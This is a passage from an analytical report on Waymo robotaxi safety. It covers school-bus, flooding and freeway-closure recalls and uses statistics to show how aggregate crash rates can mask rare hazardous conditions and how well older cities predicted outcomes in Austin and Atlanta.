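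This was a prediction failure that led to a bad plan. The car had detected the bus, and Waymo says its sensors remained fully functional as it drove past. An assessor estimating how often a detector misses things should therefore leave these incidents out. But they show how quickly experience can become outdated, because the feature existed before the August release without producing this behaviour.

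Waymo had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. It believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month.

In a later case, a person rather than the software made the perception error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January 2026 that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This was a perception error because it concerned what was in front of the car. The software presumably had low confidence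 in its own classification, since it sent the question. For a system with remote help, the useful failure rate is therefore that of the software and the helper together.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so being better than human drivers may not be a demanding standard around school buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars because most of the violations had come after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March. Violation rates can't be calculated from these numbers because the number of stopped buses the cars met isn't public. Austin's total may also be high partly because violations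 there are easier to prove. For example, the bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing vehicles.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove into it at reduced speed. On this account, the failure was in planning. Perception may have contributed if the car couldn't tell how deep the water was, but the report doesn't discuss depth.

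The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. In the weighted sum, this reduces the share of demands that involve floods but leaves the probability of failure in a flood unchanged. The remedy's effectiveness is limited by how well Waymo can predict where flooding will occur. In May, NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development.

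### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures at freeway closures are the most relevant to machine perception. One Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which makes this a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes these incidents to a failure to recognise the construction zone, a misplaced priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall report doesn't specify how many of the seven cases involved perception, planning or both.

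Like the airport sign detector, the cars in the Phoenix cases had to find a sign that closes off a paved surface. But nobody has published how many ramp closures the cars handled correctly. All 13 incidents also fell on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so counting the incidents as 13 independent misses would overstate the evidence.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give those zones higher priority. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated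 Press, 2026) describes three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and had not said publicly whether perception or planning was to blame this time.

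It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. The recall report lists 13 incidents over 38 days in spring, and Waymo later counted 11 over 40 days in autumn. If the cars drove three times as far on freeways in autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than two-thirds, but Waymo hasn't published those distances. The spring list may also be incomplete, since the company also refers to "other events".

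Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures. This is limited reassurance because, even if the entries were independent, 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 24 per cent per entry.

A second recall on the same day concerned people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. The software had to keep acting on an instruction from someone none of the car's sensors could see, which is closer to a planning problem than to missing an object in the ordinary sense. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

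### How a low overall rate can hide a dangerous condition

The weighted sum used earlier for demands also works for miles, with crash rates in place of failure probabilities. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles everywhere except in one rare condition, where it has 100 per million, about 150 times as many. The condition could be construction on a freeway at night. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the human rate stays at 3.77 throughout:

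| Share of miles in the rare condition | Overall rate per million miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 0.68 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 80% |
| 1% | 1.66 | 56% |

If the condition made up 0.01 per cent of the miles driven, it would cause about three of some 184 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Chance alone could shift a total of that size by about 27 either way, so nobody could find the problem by watching the overall rate. Sorting the crashes by condition would reveal it, because those three would have happened in only 27,000 miles. If the condition made up 1 per cent of the miles, it would cause 60 per cent of all the crashes, even though the cars would be no worse at handling it.

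Shares of mileage can change quickly as a service grows. Phoenix made up 48 per cent of the driverless miles that EVMagz listed up to June 2025, but 26 per cent of those driven in the following year. Austin's share rose from 3 to 10 per cent. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas before the November halt, so the freeway share had plenty of room to grow. The 82 per cent figure could not have shown whether such growth was safe, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

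Waymo's own figures also vary widely by type of crash. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about a sixth of the human total. In a city where they made up a third, the overall reduction would be about 75 per cent instead of 82, even if the reduction for each type stayed the same.

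### What the older cities predicted in Austin and Atlanta

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 165 injury crashes over 241.6 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That is 0.68 per million miles. An assessor who simply applied this rate to the company's two newer cities would have come close to the actual results:

| | Austin | Atlanta | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 21.1 million | 8.6 million | 29.7 million |
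| Injury crashes predicted from the older cities | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Actual injury crashes | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Expected from human drivers | 68 | 56 | 124 |

The differences between predicted and actual crashes are well within what chance would produce. Across all five cities, Waymo's crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. If the true rate were the same everywhere, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in five. So when estimating the rate of injury crashes on city streets in one city, miles driven in another should get close to full weight.

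Adjusting for human drivers' injury crash rate in each city would have made one of these predictions worse. That rate is more than three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Scaling Waymo's Phoenix rate by that ratio gives 16 injury crashes for Atlanta, more than twice the actual number.

The older cities' totals include miles driven after the newer services had opened, so this wasn't a forecast. Waymo also chose the cities and decided when its cars were ready for them, and none of the five has much snow. The result is good evidence about cities Waymo considers suitable but weaker evidence about a city picked at random.

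The older record is most useful for outcomes that have had little time to occur in a new city. Neither Austin nor Atlanta has had a serious-injury crash involving a Waymo car. At the human rate, 3.6 such crashes would be expected over the same distance in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be about 3 per cent in Austin and about 15 per cent in Atlanta. Confidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries in Atlanta therefore still depends largely on the record in other cities.

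Early local results can also mislead. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles in Austin by the middle of 2025, so the institute's sample there must have been smaller still. The study also counted crashes without injuries, so its results cannot be compared directly with Waymo's later figures. But an assessor who discarded the older cities' record because of the Austin result would probably have been too pessimistic about injuries there.

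The same record would not have helped predict the 25 school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta. An assessor would have needed to know how often cars in the older cities, running the software version planned for the new ones, met a stopped school bus, and how often they remained stopped for it.
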